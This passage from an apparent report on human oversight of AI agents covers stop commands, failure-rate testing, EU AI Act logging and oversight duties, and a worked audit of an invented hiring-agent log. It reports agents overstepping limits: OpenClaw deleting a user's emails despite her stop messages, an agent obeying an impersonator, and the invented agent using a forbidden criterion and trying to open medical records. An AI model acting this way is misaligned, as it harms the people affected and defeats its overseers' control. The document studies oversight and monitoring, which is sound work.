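In 30 of 35 cases involving agents, including self-driving cars and robots, the gap was technical. That fits the OpenClaw episode, in which Yue was entitled to stop the agent. But only six of those 30 cases involved software agents.

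The two models agreed on some questions much more than others. The last column follows from the other two by rearranging the formula for kappa:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 | 83% |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 0.32 | 41% |

Perez points out that kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category. That is a reasonable explanation for the low values in the first two rows, but less so for the third, where chance agreement is only 41% and the models still differed on two in five incidents. They often disagreed about whether a stop was available or merely possible. Yue's case shows why, since a working stop word existed but she apparently didn't know it.

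The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is fairly robust. The share was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and it rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way. However, codings that the models agree on can still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 such incidents, mostly hard ones, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that the gap was usually a lack of legal authority is much weaker. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical, and under one coding rule, the models had to code deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Both models' explanations cite this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. That assumption is extreme, but Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how these harms are classified.

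A catalogue of reported harms also can't show how often stops fail, because successful stops are rarely reported. Suppose 1,000 agents run out of control and users stop 900 of them in time. If the press reports 9 of those 900 and 40 of the other 100, users will have failed to stop the agent in time in 82% of the catalogue's cases, when the true figure is 10%.

Reports of the same event also differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a professor who told a conference that OpenClaw had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails and attributes it to a malfunction in which the agent ignored her commands. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* states in its heading that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them. Anyone coding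 the case from these summaries would miss that her messages did not match the stop words.

### Sixty stops without a failure

Testing can give a failure rate that news reports cannot. Suppose a team starts an agent, sends a stop command and checks the result, 60 times in all, and the stop works every time. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only one time in twenty:

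$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a stop command works in all 60 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. A stop command that fails one time in fifty would still have about a 30% chance of working in all 60.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
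| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in the 60 trials would raise the limit to 7.7%. The team has to define failure beforehand, for example as any new action more than five seconds after the command.

The same reasoning applies to latency. If the slowest of the 60 stops took four seconds, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of stops under those conditions take longer.

The restriction "under those conditions" matters. Yue's agent had worked for weeks on her test inbox, which was too small to trigger the compression she blames for the deletions. Sending "stop" to an idle agent 3,000 times would not show whether the command works in a long session with background processes. It would also have missed OpenClaw's main weakness, which a single trial of "STOP OPENCLAW" would have found because the program never recognised that phrase.

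A team with 60 trials should therefore vary them. It could change the wording of the stop command, send it in the middle of an action, overfill the agent's working memory, start sub-agents and interrupt the phone's connection. Dividing 60 trials among six conditions leaves only ten for each, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% for a condition with no observed failures. But a fault that occurs every time will appear in the first trial of its condition, and the team can run more trials for the conditions that matter most.

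### The cost of stopping wrongly

Making a stop easier to trigger also makes accidental stops more likely. If OpenClaw halted at any message containing "stop", "don't stop until you finish" would end the run. "Wait" was one of the original six words but isn't on the FAQ's current list, perhaps because people often type it without meaning to abort. A test should therefore include ordinary messages and count how many halt the agent.

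A stop command can also be an attack if the agent accepts it from the wrong person. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Requiring proof of identity would prevent this but would delay stops in an emergency.

Perez shows the same problem with escalators. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The operator then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

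As in the first section, when to step in depends on what each mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance that something is wrong, $H$ the harm a stop would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping needlessly, then stopping is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Suppose an agent is reorganising a shop's database and an error would cost $9,900. If a needless stop wastes $100 of work, the user should stop the agent once the chance of an error exceeds 1%. If a sudden halt would also leave the database half converted and the shop closed, costing another $9,900, the user should wait until that chance exceeds about 50%. An agent that can pause and resume cleanly is safer because its user can reasonably stop it on a slight doubt.

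A delay before irreversible actions helps when a stop command comes late. Perez proposes requiring a delay for certain actions, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deletion recoverable, except where waiting would be dangerous. If an agent must hold each deletion for ten minutes, a user who needs five minutes to reach the computer can still save every email.

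## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will soon require some AI systems to have a working stop command. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

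Many of the systems in earlier sections fall outside these rules. Separate vehicle laws cover cars and are to include corresponding requirements later. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database, though an agent that ranks job applicants generally is.

### What the Act requires

*Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

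Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. The duty for providers is in Article 19, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the duty for deployers is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

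Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

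Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article sets no other numerical requirement.

### When the duties begin

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged.

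Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For AI in products, the European Commission can limit some of the duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

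### Unfinished standards

Standards can turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

Two logging standards are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the information. Voting on the draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) closed on 11 February 2026. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Its topics include log protection, privacy, and events that help deployers monitor a system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the European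 adoption of the international standard on 14 June 2027 (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025), less than six months before the first duties apply.

Both drafts cover logging, so neither would settle what counts as effective oversight. The ISO/IEC controllability specification from the first section describes transfers of control, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, and the Act also calls for Commission guidelines on the article.

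### Should the law set numbers?

The Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It sets no response time, maximum error rate or test of whether oversight works.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. A ten-second limit on stopping a system would be far too long for an agent deleting files, but needlessly strict for a recruitment tool that holds every email for an hour before sending it. A maximum error rate would be hard to test. As with stop commands, ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, and a company could make the trials easier by planting obvious faults. Numbers written into law are also slow to change. The UN rules for automated lane keeping can set a ten-second minimum because they cover one kind of product doing one task.

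The argument against this flexibility is that a company can have formal oversight that achieves very little. Suppose one company's overseers catch 80% of planted faults and another's catch 10%. Both companies could argue that they "enabled" their staff to intervene, and the Act gives an auditor no threshold for rejecting either claim. A company can also meet the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias with little effect. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

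Gaube and colleagues warn that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control, and that organisations may blame them for failures they had no real power to prevent. They also acknowledge that regulators' criteria for oversight are hard to turn into tests.

The best compromise would be to require providers to specify numerical performance levels for human oversight but let them choose the levels. A provider would state how quickly its system stops, what share of specified faults trained overseers catch, how often those overseers intervene needlessly, and how it tested each figure. Deployers could then compare products, and an auditor could check the claims. Standards could set the test methods without imposing the same limits on a hiring tool and an insulin pump.

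### Five conditions an assessor could check

Gaube and colleagues set out five preconditions for successful oversight, which are more specific than the Act but come without pass marks. The right-hand column suggests a way to test each one:

| Condition | What it means | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Signs of a problem reach the overseer in time | Compare the overseer's screen with what the system had recorded at that moment |
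| The overseer detects it | The overseer notices the signs that matter | Plant faults among correct work and count hits and false alarms |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The overseer judges how likely and how serious the harm is | Ask for a written judgement before revealing the answer |
| The overseer is able to act | The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene | Check access rights and run an unannounced drill |
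| Intervention is feasible | An available action would address the problem | Stop the system during realistic work and count what still gets through |

A working stop button helps to meet only the last condition. An overseer who has one may still not see the problem, or may fear that using it will mean missing a productivity target.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Using it in the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. A session log might never show this, because neither person would do anything.

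### Designing the log

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It calls for evidence including a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

To answer the four questions about a session, each log entry needs a number, a time and these fields, where they apply:

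| Field | What to record | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clock source | Which clock supplied the time, and its likely error | Speed |
| Control state | Who is in charge after the entry | Handover |
| Proposed action | What the system intended to do, and why | Boundaries, override |
| Executed action | What it did, including attempts that a safeguard blocked | Boundaries |
| Reason for handover | Request, override, fault or end of task | Handover |
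| Context passed on | What the new controller received | Handover |
| What the overseer saw | The information on screen and any details the overseer opened | Speed, override |
| Decision | Who decided what | Override |
| Time of effect | When the decision took effect | Speed, override |
| Outcome | What resulted, and who judged it | Override |

The proposed and executed actions need separate fields because an overseer may change an action, or the system may do something other than what it proposed. The log should also identify the rules in force during the session, so that an auditor does not judge it by rules adopted later.

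The decision field is more useful with fixed categories than with free text alone. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes between pausing a process, taking detailed control of it, temporarily changing its data, thresholds or rules, and rejecting or modifying a single decision. He treats interventions as temporary and says it should be clear to users when the system has resumed control. The log therefore needs an entry for when the person takes control and another for when the system resumes it.

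### Auditing a session

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants. Under its rules, the agent needs a recruiter's approval to reject anyone, must not count career gaps against applicants, and must not open staff medical records. All times in this shortened log come from one server clock:

| Line | Time | In charge | Action or decision | Seen or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Agent | Session starts | Rules, version 3 |
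| 2 | 09:30:00 | Shared: recruiter must approve emails | Agent proposes 30 rejection emails | Names and scores, with reasons behind a link |
| 3 | 09:30:06 | Agent | Recruiter approves all 30 | Link not opened |
| 4 | 09:30:10 | Agent | First email goes out, then one every five seconds | Progress bar |
| 5 | 09:30:45 | Agent | Recruiter opens the link | Reasons, including "career gap" for 12 applicants |
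| 6 | 09:31:03 | Agent | Recruiter presses stop | "Stopping" |
| 7 | 09:31:15 | Nobody | Fourteenth email goes out; agent halts and releases control | "Stopped" |
| 8 | 09:31:40 | Recruiter | Recruiter accepts control | Lists of 14 sent and 16 held emails |
| 9 | 09:48:00 | Agent | Recruiter sends 10 held emails, cancels 6 and restarts agent | No explanation passed to agent |
| 10 | 09:55:20 | Agent | Agent tries to open staff medical records; software blocks it | No alert |

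A second recruiter later judges all 30 applications without seeing the log. She finds that 12 applicants should have stayed in the process, the same 12 whom the agent had marked down for career gaps. Five of their rejections went out before the first recruiter pressed stop, one went out afterwards, and the first recruiter cancelled the other six.

Control passed correctly only in part. The agent released control at 09:31:15 and the recruiter accepted it at 09:31:40, so nobody was in charge for 25 seconds. This did no visible harm because the remaining emails were on hold. The recruiter received the right context, a list of what had and had not gone out. The return at 09:48 was worse because the recruiter gave the agent no explanation and changed no settings, so the agent could make the same mistake with the next batch.

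**Did the agent stay within its boundaries?** The agent obeyed the rule on approval, since line 3 comes before the first email. It broke the rule on career gaps. The recruiter's approval does not excuse this, because she had not seen the reasons and did not grant an exception. An auditor could count this as one faulty criterion that affected 12 people. Line 10 records an attempted breach that a safeguard blocked. Nobody received an alert, so it might have gone unnoticed without the audit.

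**How fast was the intervention?** The need arose at 09:30:00, when the agent proposed the wrong rejections, and the stop took full effect 75 seconds later, at 09:31:15. The last 12 of those seconds came after the recruiter pressed stop. Her own response time was 63 seconds if the first sign of trouble was the link, which was there from the start, or 18 seconds if it was the text behind the link.

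Stopping the batch was right because it contained 12 wrongful rejections, and the stop prevented 6 of them. An instant stop would have prevented 7, so 5 of the 6 that went through did so before she pressed the button. The main failure was the approval at line 3, where the recruiter spent six seconds on 30 people, an average of 0.2 seconds each, without opening the reasons.

The design is partly to blame. Showing the reasons on the first screen might have prevented the approval. If the system had held emails for two minutes after approval, the recruiter's stop would have blocked all 12.

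It is harder to say whether this session met Article 14. The recruiter could override the agent and halt it, and did both. The Act doesn't specify whether 12 seconds is too long for a stop, or whether reasons that a person must click a link to see are enough to help them interpret the output correctly.

The audit also depends on fields that Article 12 does not list. A log of only proposals, approvals and emails would show that a recruiter approved 30 rejections, but not that she had never opened the reasons for them. A provider might still argue that such a log was enough under Article 12.

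### Can the auditor trust the log?

A company that fears a lawsuit has a motive to change line 3 to "link opened". One defence is to give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\|$ means joining the two together, and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing line 3 changes its fingerprint and every one after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. This makes later changes detectable, but it cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

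Missing entries need other checks. Numbered entries show a gap in the middle of a log but not a missing end. The invented log has no closing entry, so the session may have continued after 09:55:20, or someone may have deleted the rest. A closing entry, or a regular signal that recording is still working, would help the auditor tell whether the end is missing. The system may also fail to log an event. The auditor can look for these omissions by comparing the log with independent records, such as the mail server's count of emails sent.

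Clock errors matter most when two devices supply the times. Suppose the recruiter's laptop recorded the stop at 09:31:03, accurate to within two seconds, and a mail server recorded the last email's time, accurate to within one second. The errors add up, so a stop measured at 12 seconds could have taken 9 to 15 seconds. If both times came from one clock that was always a minute fast, the difference would still be correct.

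A larger error can reverse the order of events. If the laptop's clock were ten seconds slow, it would date the approval to 09:29:56, before the agent had proposed anything. An auditor would notice that but might miss a smaller error, so the log should record each clock's source and when it was last synchronised.

### The cost to the people in the log

A log detailed enough to judge the agent also records how long the recruiter takes over each decision, what she chooses not to read and when she is away from her desk. A manager could use this record to rank staff or look for grounds to dismiss someone.

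The Act gives human overseers limited protection. Under Article 26, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Where data protection law requires a privacy risk assessment, the deployer must use the provider's information to carry it out. Article 26 contains no rule on how closely an employer may record the overseers.

An employer can reduce the intrusion without losing much evidence. The system can record what the recruiter saw by storing which version of the screen it displayed and which links she opened, rather than filming her or tracking her eyes. It can replace her name with a code and let only the auditor look up who she is. Applicants deserve the same care, so the log can identify their files by number instead of copying them.

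Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Keeping detailed records for six months is a lot of surveillance, but an applicant may not suspect discrimination until seven months have passed. A sensible period would cover the time people have to bring a complaint. The employer could set a much shorter period for details that are unlikely to matter in a complaint, such as pauses between clicks.

Staff who know that someone will read the log may also change how they work to look good in it. If auditors counted opened links, the recruiter could open all 30 explanations for one second each. Her review would take 30 seconds instead of six and look five times as thorough, even if she read nothing. If they counted interventions, she would have a reason to stop the agent unnecessarily. Productivity targets, by contrast, can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly, as Gaube and colleagues note.

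Finding a fault is much harder to fake. The company could occasionally add an invented applicant whom the agent wrongly proposes to reject, and see whether the recruiter notices. She should know that such tests happen but not when. If her individual results didn't affect pay decisions, she would have less reason to focus on passing the tests or to hide a mistake the company needs to know about.
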